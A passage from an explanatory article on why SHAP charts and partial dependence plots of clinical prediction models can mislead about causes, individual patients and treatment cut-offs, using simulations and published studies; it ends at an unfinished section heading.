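Carriero and colleagues then built a simulation in which they set the causes themselves, so they could compare a SHAP chart with the true causes. The outcome is kidney disease, and its direct causes are high blood pressure, age and diabetes. Smoking causes high blood pressure, and so indirectly causes kidney disease. Diabetes leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which does not affect the kidneys in this simulation. Age and kidney disease both make a hospital stay more likely.

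Carriero and colleagues used XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, to train a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. The model diagnosed kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription. The features did not include diabetes. When tested on 100,000 other simulated patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.80 and good calibration. The researchers computed SHAP values for the training patients, using a random 5,000 of them as the reference group.

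| Feature | True role | What the SHAP chart showed |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | No effect on the kidneys | Strongest feature, raising predicted risk |
| High blood pressure | Direct cause | Much stronger than smoking |
| Age | Direct cause; risk rises with age | Older age lowered predicted risk |
| Smoking | Cause, by way of blood pressure | Weakest feature |

A reviewer would have little to complain about in this model's performance, yet three of the four rows would mislead someone looking for causes.

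Insulin ranks first because diabetes is missing from the data. Diabetes is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the feature and the outcome. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, 150 of those take insulin, and kidney disease affects 40% of people with diabetes and 10% of everyone else. Then 40% of insulin users have kidney disease, against about 12% of non-users, and a model without a diabetes column will use that gap. Among people with diabetes, the rate is 40% with or without insulin. A clinician who stopped a patient's insulin because of the chart would lower the predicted risk from 40% to 12% without improving the patient's kidneys, and the patient's blood sugar would rise.

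Carriero and colleagues think that insulin would probably stop being important if the records included diabetes. A feature-importance chart doesn't show which variables are missing from the data, and Padmanabhan and colleagues likewise caution that a high SHAP value may point to an unmeasured factor. The same doubt arises with real patients. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models for a severe gallbladder inflammation, discusses a SHAP analysis that picked out low blood potassium or sodium, which 87.7% of patients with gangrene had, compared with 48.1% of the others. This doesn't show that correcting a patient's potassium or sodium would help, because the review lists several other explanations for the link, including how ill the patients already were, treatments they had received, and when the laboratory took the measurement.

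Smoking ranks last for a different reason. In this simulation, smoking harms the kidneys only by raising blood pressure, which makes high blood pressure a mediator, or intermediate step between cause and outcome. Once the model has a patient's blood pressure, smoking adds almost nothing to the prediction. A clinician who took the short bar to mean that smoking is harmless might not advise quitting, which would have prevented some of the high blood pressure. Conditional SHAP, which shares credit among correlated features, would probably give smoking a longer bar, but it would do the same for owning a home blood-pressure monitor.

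The age result comes from the choice of patients. Hospital admission is a collider, a variable caused by two others (here age and kidney disease). Studying only people with the same value of a collider, such as only admitted patients, can create or reverse a link between its causes. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 younger people and 10% of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Hospitals admit 50% of the younger people with the disease and 2% of those without it, and 60% of the older people with the disease and 30% of those without it. The hospitals then have 44 younger patients, of whom 25 (57%) have kidney disease, and 330 older patients, of whom 60 (18%) do. Older people have twice the risk of younger people in the population, but appear to have about two-thirds less risk among hospital patients.

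The model is right that younger people on that ward are more likely to have kidney disease, and Carriero and colleagues say the feature could be worth keeping if the model will be used in similar hospitals. It would be a mistake to apply the pattern outside the hospital, for example by having general practitioners test their younger patients instead of their older ones.

Collider bias can also arise without any selection of patients, when certain features are put in the same model. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. In their invented formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. With a glucose reading of 150, the chance of diabetes is above 99% if the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only about 21% if the patient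 ate 110 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Both predictions are sensible, but on a SHAP chart a large breakfast appears to protect against diabetes.

In a second simulated example, Martin and Haufe replaced breakfast with body mass index and added a measure of average blood sugar. A higher body mass index on its own was associated with more diabetes, but in the SHAP chart for all three features, it lowered the predicted risk. A clinician would be unlikely to recommend weight gain because of this chart, but might well conclude that the patient's weight was not a problem.

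A feature can also rank high because it is an effect of the disease, as glucose is of diabetes in these examples. Models that diagnose a disease rely heavily on its effects, and an importance score does not distinguish effects from causes. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) used algorithms that try to infer the direction of cause and effect from health records. The resulting graphs had some arrows from patient features to heart failure and others from heart failure to patient features.

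### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real case, a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

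Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. But the model was supposed to guide admission decisions, so a hospital that trusted its prediction could have sent asthmatic patients home, where their risk would have been much higher than average.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they had no way to find out what similar patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned that asthma lowered risk, anyone could see the coefficient and change it.

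Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They used a model that has one curve for each feature plus a few pairwise interactions. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and the asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. Skipping a blood urea test would not make anyone healthier, but predicted risk was also lower for patients with no blood urea measurement, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

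A bar chart of average importance would have hidden the asthma problem, because a reader who saw asthma halfway down the chart would assume that it raised the risk. A beeswarm plot would have shown that the model linked asthma to lower risk, but not the reason for the link.

Unlike insulin in the kidney simulation, asthma probably did affect survival, through the care it triggered. The pattern therefore depended on hospitals giving that care, and a decision to change that practice would have made the pattern false.

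### The Table 2 fallacy

The same mistake occurs in ordinary regression, and epidemiologists had a name for it several years before SHAP existed. Medical papers often describe their patients in Table 1 and list regression results in Table 2, with one row for the exposure under study and one for each variable that the analysts adjusted for. The rows look alike, so readers interpret them the same way. Westreich and Greenland (2013) explain why they shouldn't in *The Table 2 Fallacy*.

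Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke, with adjustment for smoking and age:

$$\log \text{odds(stroke)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age}$$

If age affects smoking, both affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect stroke, then the coefficients in the three rows measure different kinds of effect. $\beta_1$ measures the whole effect of HIV, $\beta_2$ measures only the part of smoking's effect that does not run through HIV, and $\beta_3$ measures only the part of age's effect that does not run through smoking or HIV.

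Suppose an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and stroke. The coefficient for HIV, the exposure the model was designed to study, is still correct because adjusting for smoking blocks the path from the unmeasured factor to HIV. But the smoking coefficient is now confounded. The age coefficient is also wrong, because age and the unmeasured factor both influence smoking. That makes smoking a collider, and adjusting for a collider links its causes.

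The usual advice is to build a separate model for each causal question, as *Reflection on modern methods* recommends. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says that the coefficients of the adjustment variables aren't worth reporting. A SHAP chart of a prediction model is weaker evidence about causes than Table 2, because the HIV study's adjustment variables were at least chosen to isolate one effect, while a typical prediction model's variables aren't chosen to isolate the effect of any factor.

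In a study of COVID-19 deaths, the association between smoking and death changed direction depending on which other factors were in the model. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, analysed the records of 17,278,392 adults in England, of whom 10,926 died. With adjustment for age and sex only, current smokers had a higher risk of death. With all the factors in the model, their hazard ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.97), as if smoking protected them. When the researchers added the other factors one at a time, chronic respiratory disease accounted for most of the change. Smoking causes much of that disease, so adjusting for the disease removes part of smoking's harm from the estimate. With adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity alone, the ratio was 1.07 (0.98 to 1.18), which is consistent with a small harm or none.

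Williamson and colleagues warned readers not to interpret the estimates causally, but others misread results of this type. According to *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025), such misreadings contributed to a belief that smoking protects against infection with the virus, which led to fruitless research on nicotine and possibly to more smoking.

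Prediction studies often interpret predictors as causes, even in good journals. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields in *Prediction or causality?*. Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 (30%) gave their predictors a causal interpretation, often by suggesting that changing them would improve the patient's prognosis. For example, a paper on a dementia risk score concluded that a higher body mass index was protective. Romo and colleagues found a higher proportion in a narrower review of studies on drug-resistant tuberculosis and HIV. Of 30 papers with a predictive question or method, 15 interpreted predictors as causes and 19 proposed interventions on them.

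Many recent SHAP papers include the caveat that a feature's importance doesn't show that it causes the outcome. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, states that a high importance for embryo quality or age is not evidence that changing it would change the outcome. The rest of a paper's discussion is not always consistent with this caveat. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, on patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, acknowledges that its top predictors may be markers of disease severity, but then suggests that the models could help to guide "therapeutic optimization", subject to further validation. Using the model to identify patients who are likely to respond poorly and follow them more closely would be a fair use of a prediction, but choosing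 a different treatment for them requires knowing what that treatment would do.

### Can a causal version of SHAP fix this?

Researchers have proposed several causal versions of SHAP, which try to represent what would happen if someone changed the patient. These versions need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from every cause to each of its effects. The common "interventional" SHAP is not causal, despite its name. It changes only the patient's record, for example by replacing "insulin: yes" with "insulin: no", and computes the model's new prediction.

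Shapley methods that use a causal graph differ in how much of it they need. Causal Shapley values require all of it, according to *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Asymmetric Shapley values can work with part of it, and give causes priority over their effects when dividing credit among the features. The paper notes that these methods typically assume experts will supply the graph.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley (for "causal context") is one of the newest, and it targets collider bias. Ordinary Shapley values ask how much breakfast tells us about diabetes once we have observed the glucose reading. The cc-Shapley version asks how much breakfast would tell us if somebody had set the glucose level from outside:

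$$I_{do(S)}(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is the feature being scored, $S$ is the group of features already included, and $do(S)$ means setting their values by intervention. A glucose level set by intervention carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so it can no longer create a false link between them. Breakfast therefore scores zero, and glucose's score includes the extra precision that comes from knowing about breakfast. In the second example, body mass index raises the risk again, as it should.

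This is an improvement, but it doesn't give clinicians the effect of changing a feature, because the formula intervenes on the other features and only observes the one it is scoring. Even if the kidney data included diabetes, insulin would keep some credit, because insulin considered alone is associated with kidney disease. Glucose also scores high in the breakfast example, although it is a result of diabetes. An earlier variant, do-Shapley, does intervene on the scored feature, and Martin and Haufe point out that it gives every feature zero importance in cases like this. They count that as a drawback because they want to know which features are relevant to the diagnosis. But zero for both features is the right answer for a clinician who wants to know what to change to prevent diabetes.

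Martin and Haufe acknowledge their method's limits. It needs the causal graph, and it assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the variables, an assumption that fails in the insulin case. It is also slow because its full form fits two models for each feature in each possible context, and the 28 features of the *E. coli* model give about 134 million contexts per feature. Their one real data set contains measurements of eight proteins whose causal links are already known.

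Ng and colleagues try to learn the graph from the data instead, using the PC algorithm. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that turn out to be independent given some of the others. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. Often several graphs fit the data equally well, so the method estimates a set of possible effects for each feature. It combines these into a weight and multiplies the feature's SHAP value by it.

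The approach can lower the ranking of correlated factors that don't cause the outcome, but it fails when there are hidden confounders. In the kidney simulation, across the whole population and not just the hospital, insulin and high blood pressure are unrelated to each other, and each is linked to kidney disease. Under the algorithm's rules, that pattern indicates two causes of a common effect, so it would draw an arrow from insulin to kidney disease. The "causal" chart would then repeat the original mistake while appearing more authoritative.

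Causal attributions are also hard to check. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) introduces a faster method, but it could compare its attributions with exact causal effects only on synthetic data, because the true effect for each case is known only there. Better prediction models won't remove this difficulty. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether large models pre-trained for tables can recover the true importance of each variable in a simulated population. The paper notes that even this true importance describes predictive information, not the effect of intervening, so a model could recover it perfectly and still rank insulin first.

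Carriero and colleagues observe that a causal graph is rarely available for a clinical model with many features. The *E. coli* model's 28 features form 378 pairs, and for each pair somebody would need to decide whether one feature directly affects the other, in which direction, and whether something unrecorded influences both. This is known for a few well-studied pairs. If it were known for all of them, a clinician considering less sedation could use that knowledge to estimate the effect of sedation directly and would have little need for a chart of the other 27 features.

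### What if the top features make medical sense?

A common reply is that the top features are usually the ones a doctor would expect, as in Mazza and colleagues' review of sepsis models. The argument is that a model that found these by itself has learned some medicine and deserves some trust. Zhang and colleagues warn against causal readings, but they also say that interpretability can turn statistical predictions into "clinical insights".

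But markers make medical sense too. Kidney specialists would expect more kidney disease among patients on insulin, so insulin at the top of the chart would easily pass this test. The reversed effect of age would fail, although that pattern is accurate for the hospital's patients. Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model is sound on its face.

People with medical knowledge usually choose the variables that a model can use. If analysts collect lactate, age and signs of organ failure because doctors already associate them with death, the top of the ranking will look medically plausible whichever of them comes first. Clinicians are inclined to accept explanations that match what they already believe, so they find a familiar list even more persuasive.

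An explanation of a model's prediction can look right for one patient and wrong for the next. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, shows two brain scans that a model correctly classified as cancer. In one, the region the model relied on largely overlapped the tumour, but in the other it was the eyeball. Someone who had seen only the first scan could reasonably have thought that the model recognised tumours.

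It is still worth checking whether a model's patterns make medical sense, since an implausible rule exposed the asthma problem. But implausibility alone doesn't determine what to do about a pattern. The age pattern in the kidney model and the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model both contradict medical expectations, yet both correctly describe the patients in their data. The age pattern does no harm if doctors use the model to diagnose similar inpatients, but the asthma pattern could have killed people because the model would have been used to decide whom to admit.

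Some high-ranked features are causes. High blood pressure damages the kidneys, both in the simulation and in real patients, and doctors are right to treat it. The evidence for treating it comes from clinical trials, and would be just as strong if blood pressure had ranked last.

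## Does the average pattern hold for the patient in the bed?

Even a perfectly stable ranking is an average over thousands of patients. It can describe the group correctly and still be wrong for every person in it, so it may not apply to the patient a clinician is treating.

### Effects that cancel out

A hypothetical model predicts the risk of death from two yes/no features: whether the patient takes a certain drug and whether the patient has kidney disease. Half the patients take the drug, half have kidney disease, and the two are independent. Predicted risk is 20% for patients not taking the drug. For patients taking it, it is 10% if their kidneys are healthy and 30% if they have kidney disease.

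To draw the partial dependence plot for the drug, the analyst sets the drug to "no" for every patient, which gives an average prediction of 20%. Setting it to "yes" for every patient gives predictions of 10% for half of them and 30% for the other half, which also average 20%. The plot is therefore flat, as if the drug made no difference.

SHAP gives the drug a small attribution. The baseline prediction is 20%, and the expected prediction stays at 20% if we know only that the patient takes the drug. If we know only that the kidneys are healthy, it falls to 15%, the average of 20% without the drug and 10% with it. For a patient who takes the drug and has healthy kidneys, the drug contributes 0 points if SHAP adds it first and −5 points (from 15% to 10%) if SHAP adds it second. Its attribution is the average of the two, −2.5 points. The same steps give the rest of the table, in percentage points.

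| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP, drug | SHAP, kidneys | Change in prediction if the patient starts or stops the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, healthy kidneys | 20% | +2.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| Drug, healthy kidneys | 10% | −2.5 | −7.5 | +10 |
| No drug, kidney disease | 20% | −2.5 | +2.5 | +10 |
| Drug, kidney disease | 30% | +2.5 | +7.5 | −10 |
| Mean absolute value | | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

The bar chart would put kidney disease first with 5 points and the drug second with 2.5. Yet giving the drug moves every patient's prediction by 10 points, down if the kidneys are healthy and up if they are not. No patient in the table has the zero change of the partial dependence plot or the 2.5 points of the bar chart. (These are changes in the model's prediction, not treatment effects.)

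A flat curve might at least make a careful reader suspicious. If only one patient in ten has kidney disease, however, the curve falls from 20% without the drug to 12% with it. The drug then looks helpful, even though the prediction for patients with kidney disease still rises by 10 points.

*REPID* (2022) calls this problem "aggregation bias" and warns that global explanations often do not hold for many individuals. It proposes splitting the cases into groups within which the feature has a similar effect, and drawing one curve per group. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) does this for bike rentals, where the hour of the day affects predicted demand differently on working days and days off. A software package, *Effector* (2024), adds a score for how much of the variation in a model's predictions the curves reproduce. In the drug example, the average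 curves reproduce half of the variation, and splitting the patients by kidney disease raises that to all of it. A flat curve with "50%" printed next to it would be much harder to misread. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) shows that the averaging can be exploited to deliberately manipulate a partial dependence plot, and the score would help against that too.

Clinical papers sometimes split their charts this way. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, a study of acute kidney injury, computed SHAP values separately for patients with normal, slightly reduced and clearly reduced kidney function at the start. Surgery contributed fairly little in every group, but shock had higher mean SHAP values in patients whose kidneys were already impaired, a difference that a single bar for all patients would not show.

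Analysts can split only on features they recorded, and small groups give noisy curves. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that differences between patients' curves can reflect noise or overfitting as well as real differences between patients.

### One patient's chart

Even without interactions, a patient's top features can differ from those on the chart, as they did for the patient with the rare condition in the first example.

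In *An artificial intelligence interpretable tool to predict risk of deep vein thrombosis*, Tabari, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied 21,549 patients who had heat treatment to close faulty leg veins. Of these, 1.59% developed a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein) within 30 days. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.711, and its top four features across all patients were body mass index, platelet count, white-cell count and age. When they examined the model's prediction for a 67-year-old woman, her top features came in a different order. They explain that each patient follows a different path through the model's decision trees, so the prediction for one patient may depend almost entirely on platelets while many others depend on body mass index.

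That explanation of why the order changed is fair, but Tabari and colleagues then misread the patient's chart. Her body mass index (BMI) of 25.25 lowered her prediction by 0.91 on the model's log scale, and her age lowered it by 0.21. They conclude that older age and a "high BMI" reduced her risk. But the average BMI in the study was 30.45, so hers was low for this group, and the chart fits the usual finding that lighter patients have fewer clots. A busy clinician could misread the chart in the same way, since even the people who built the model did.

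The model's predictions were also weak. Tabari and colleagues report a sensitivity of 1.00, a specificity of 0.047 and an accuracy of 98.5%. With so few clots, that sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 6%. The reported accuracy fits if the two figures were swapped, in which case the model flagged only about one in twenty of the patients who went on to have a clot.

Local explanations solve part of the problem with averages, because they use the patient's own values and keep the plus and minus signs. But Bilodeau and colleagues warned that they can't be relied on to show how the prediction would change if one of those values changed. In the drug example, a patient who takes the drug and has healthy kidneys has an attribution of −2.5 for the drug. If the patient stopped taking it, the prediction would rise by 10 points, not the 2.5 a reader would expect from the attribution.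 The drug's attribution would rise by 5 points, from −2.5 to +2.5. The other 5 points would appear in the kidney attribution, which would go from −7.5 to −2.5 although the kidneys had not changed.

### Three ways to misread a SHAP dependence plot

A clinician might instead look at many patients' attributions together. A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per patient, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes how a doctor could make a mistake with such a plot. In the example, the doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient has an attribution of −0.22 for age.

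Similar patients of about the same age have about the same attribution for age in some models but not in others, so a doctor who assumes this stability may be wrong. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on a public heart-disease data set and plotted one patient with the 50 most similar patients. Even among those of nearly the same age, some had positive attributions for age and others had negative ones.

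The doctor might also make the mistake of extrapolating from the plot. If the dots are below zero at age 43 and at zero at age 53, the doctor might conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher in ten years. The doctor might also take a plot that rises from left to right as proof that predicted risk always increases with age.

Either conclusion could be wrong. With another model, Günther and colleagues found a patient whose neighbours' dots rose with age. When they changed only that patient's age and recomputed the prediction, it fell.

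A variation on the drug example shows how this can happen. Suppose three-quarters of patients have kidney disease. Predicted risk is still 20% for everyone not taking the drug, but taking it raises the prediction to 32% for patients with kidney disease and lowers it to 16% for those with healthy kidneys.

| | Drug's SHAP value without the drug | Drug's SHAP value with the drug | Prediction without the drug | Prediction with the drug |
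|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | −5 | +5 | 20% | 32% |
| Healthy kidneys | −1 | +1 | 20% | 16% |

For patients with healthy kidneys, the drug lowers predicted risk by 4 points. The dependence plot suggests that it raises predicted risk, because every patient taking the drug is above every patient not taking it. With two independent features, the drug's attribution changes by the average of the patient's own change in predicted risk (−4) and the average change over all patients (+8), so it rises by 2. The attribution for the kidneys falls by 6, but the drug's plot does not show this.

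### Why additive models are safer

This mismatch disappears if the model is additive, meaning that its prediction is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d) + \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Each term averages zero over the patients, and the last part is the baseline. In such a model, the attribution for age is the age term $f_1(x_1)$, and no other feature can alter it. If the plot rises by 0.3 between ages 43 and 53, then every patient's prediction would rise by 0.3 over those years. Conversely, Günther and colleagues show that if every attribution depends only on its own feature, the model must be additive.

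Logistic regression without interaction terms is additive on the log-odds scale, so a given change in a feature moves every patient's risk in the same direction, but not by the same number of percentage points.

An additive model may be nearly as accurate as a more flexible one when there are only a few features. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of model on 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. Logistic regression without interactions had an AUROC of 0.84, the same as a neural network and slightly better than a random forest.

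However, additive models are safe only in that their plots describe them correctly. In the original drug example, where half the patients have kidney disease, the best additive model would ignore the drug and predict 15% for patients with healthy kidneys and 25% for those with kidney disease. Every prediction would be off by 5 percentage points because the model would miss the interaction between the drug and kidney disease. Its plot for the drug would still describe the model accurately.

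*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses separate effects in regions of the data where interactions are weak. It finds these regions by measuring heterogeneity, roughly how far individual patients' curves for a feature spread around the average curve. In the original drug example, the average curve is flat and the heterogeneity is 5 points. Splitting the patients by kidney disease reduces the heterogeneity to zero.

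### What the cards add

Günther and colleagues accept that most models won't be additive, and propose that anyone who supplies an explanation also supply an "explanation card" stating which conclusions the explanation supports. In their heart disease example, the model gives a patient a score of 0.565 and classifies the patient as sick. The card describes the region around that patient, defined by the 50 most similar patients, and includes a dependence plot of those patients for each feature. A line through the dots shows the feature's estimated effect on the prediction.

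The plot has a useful addition, a pair of dotted lines marking the largest and smallest changes in the prediction among the similar patients. The software finds these by varying the feature step by step for each patient and recomputing the prediction. If the lines are close together, the plot is a reasonable guide to how the prediction would change. If they are far apart, the card shows a warning not to use the plot that way. In the drug example they would be very far apart, because the same change raises the prediction by 10 points for some patients and lowers it by 10 for others.

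Günther and colleagues also prove that if each feature's attribution depends almost entirely on that feature's own value among similar patients, the model is close to additive for those patients. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added, because the bound on the error grows with the square of their number. For the 28-feature *E. coli* model, the bound is 784 times the variation allowed in each attribution.

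The idea is good because it makes the supplier of the model do the checking, and Günther and colleagues suggest that it could also help suppliers meet transparency duties under the EU's AI Act. In the example, however, the "similar" patients are not very similar, since the region covers men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol between 157 and 325 mg/dl. A plot of this one patient's own predictions at different ages would be simpler and more specific. Also, nobody has yet tested whether the cards help. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work and admit that cards for SHAP are more technical than the ones they designed for loan applicants.

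Like the plots, the cards describe one model. Another model that performs equally well might give the same patient a different risk to explain.

### How far good models disagree about one person

Yusufujiang and colleagues picked ten patients at random and compared the five models' predictions for them. One patient had a 36% chance of a clot according to logistic regression, 37% according to the neural network and 3% according to the random forest. Since 19% of all the patients had a clot, the models' baselines should be near that figure. The attributions for this patient would then add up to about +18 percentage points for the neural network and about −16 for the random forest, so they would explain opposite conclusions.

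The random forest was poorly calibrated, which accounts for some of the gap, and the study tested the models on the same patients it used to train them. But well-calibrated models disagreed too. For another patient, ordinary logistic regression gave 1.1% and the neural network 1.2%, while a version of logistic regression that shrinks its coefficients gave 2.8%, above the study's 2% threshold for considering a clot possible.

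Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, found similar disagreement with a stronger test. They trained five kinds of model on 23,034 American heart-attack patients to predict death within 30 days, and tested them on 17,796 patients from other countries. The AUROCs were all 0.82 or 0.83 and calibration was good, yet predictions for individuals differed substantially. They propose reporting how many similar patients each prediction effectively rests on:

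$$N^* = \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{\text{Var}(\hat p)}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the patient's predicted risk, and $\text{Var}(\hat p)$ is how much that prediction varies when the model is trained on different samples of patients. For a patient with a 10% risk, an effective sample size of 100 would mean a standard error of 3 percentage points.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Standard error at a 10% risk |
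|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 0.6 points |
| Logistic regression with shrinkage (elastic net) | 1,930 | 0.7 points |
| XGBoost | 353 | 1.6 points |
| Neural network | 193 | 2.2 points |
| Random forest | 4 | 15 points |

The random forest used default settings, so a tuned one might do better. Even with logistic regression, some patients were so unusual that their predictions were based on the equivalent of 12 people, in a data set of 23,034. These figures cover only sampling uncertainty and assume that the model has the right form.

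Developers' choices can affect a patient's predicted risk much more than the sample used for training. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) built 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was cancerous, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. They trained 594 combinations of model type, way of measuring the tumour, method for handling missing values and training hospital on 100 different samples each. When only the sample varied, increasing its size from 400 to 10,000 patients narrowed the range containing the middle 95% of a patient's predictions from an average of 22 percentage points to 4. When everything varied, the average range was still 39 points with 10,000 patients. For one patient it was 99 points, even though the average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.93.

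If doctors operated whenever a model predicted a risk of 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models would disagree with the majority about a given patient. Larger training sets barely changed that figure, though they were synthetic. Barreñada and colleagues think their results understate the real uncertainty, partly because every model used the same six features.

Chance in the training process adds to the spread. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients, changing only the random seed. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, a neural network's predictions typically spanned 14 percentage points, while logistic regression fitted with a standard solver gave the same predictions every time. When each run used a new sample of patients, the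 spans were 49 points for the neural network and 26 for logistic regression, although the models were almost equally accurate overall. In a second test, on heart-attack patients, predictions varied most for those at high risk, but most of these patients were far enough above the 7% threshold that the variation would not have changed the decision.

Risk scores that doctors already use also classify some people differently. *Clinically Relevant Discordance Between SCORE2 and REGICOR in Spanish Workers* compared two cardiovascular risk scores. SCORE2 classified 14,387 workers as high-risk whom REGICOR did not, and only 1,230 were high-risk on both. Part of this probably comes from differences in how the scores define an event and high risk. *Using SCORE2 with a risk chart or online calculator* reports that SCORE2's printed chart and online calculator both matched the observed rates well, but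 could give the same person substantially different results, partly because the chart rounds age.

Barreñada and colleagues still support using a prediction model that improves decisions across a population, even if an equally good model would treat some individuals differently. Steyerberg (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, similarly urges great caution with individual risk estimates but maintains that decisions made with them are better than decisions made without them. These are good arguments for using a model's estimate but much weaker ones for using a patient's feature chart, because the population benefit comes from sorting patients roughly correctly, and models can do that while attributing the same patient's risk to different features.

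A model's predictions can at least include a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* notes that most models give a single number with no interval, and recommends adding one, though not always showing it to patients. This information can be clinically useful. In *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a study of coronary artery disease, about a fifth of the patients had a low predicted risk that the method marked as uncertain, and they had substantially more events than patients whose low risk was more certain.

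### What the clinician knows that the model does not

Barreñada and colleagues point out that a predicted risk is always the risk of a group, the people who share the patient's values for the model's features. Adding a feature puts the patient in a different group with a different risk. This is the reference class problem, and no amount of data removes it. A clinician at the bedside knows many things that would change the group if the model included them.

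The data are missing some factors that could plausibly affect a patient's chance of a clot. Tabari and colleagues list which vein was treated, how experienced the doctor was and how the procedure was done. The doctor who performed the procedure already knows all three.

Clinical judgement can also be a feature. Yusufujiang and colleagues' models included the doctor's opinion on whether another diagnosis was at least as likely as a clot. Doctors thought so for 55% of the patients without a clot and only 20% of those with one. This opinion and a blood test called D-dimer were the two most important features in all five models. These findings support combining judgement with the other evidence, since relying on the opinion alone would have missed one in five clots. The opinion was available to the models only because the original studies asked doctors to record it.

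Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients how many similar people a prediction is based on, and which features define "similar". A patient who learns that those people were similar to her in age and illnesses might ask whether any were women, and the doctor may then give the prediction less weight.

The record can also be out of date. Suppose the patient in the drug example had healthy kidneys on admission, but creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) has doubled overnight and the patient has almost stopped passing urine. The model's input is still "no kidney disease", so giving the drug would lower the predicted risk from 20% to 10%. With the correct input, the drug would raise the predicted risk to 30%.

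## Can a cut-off or a treatment rule be read off the pattern?

A bar chart ranks features but doesn't show the level at which any of them becomes dangerous. A partial dependence plot seems to show that level, because its horizontal axis uses the feature's own units and a reader can look for the point where the curve starts to rise. Joachim, Sparks and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations*, propose using such points in hospital protocols.

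One study covered 517,826 first-time hip and knee replacements in the United States. In 6.67% of cases the patient had at least one of 13 kinds of complication within 30 days, such as an infection, a blood clot or an unplanned readmission. A random forest with 20 features predicted these complications with an AUROC of 0.678. On its partial dependence plots, predicted risk rose faster once hematocrit (the share of the blood's volume that is red cells) fell below about 38%, and once the operation lasted longer than 120 minutes.

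Joachim and colleagues argue that guideline writers need statements about populations. SHAP gives every patient a different number, while a partial dependence plot gives one curve for everybody, and they describe the thresholds on that curve as "directly translatable to institutional protocols". The argument has some merit, because a hospital can't base a protocol on half a million waterfall charts, one per patient, and a rule about checking for anaemia before surgery needs a cut-off.

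The paper acknowledges that records of past care limit what it can conclude about causes, that its model is only moderately accurate, and that average curves can't guide advice to one patient. It calls the cut-offs a proof of concept and says the models should be fully optimised and externally validated before anyone adopts the cut-offs. These caveats are sensible, but even a more accurate model wouldn't justify turning a curve into a protocol.

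### How firm are the cut-offs?

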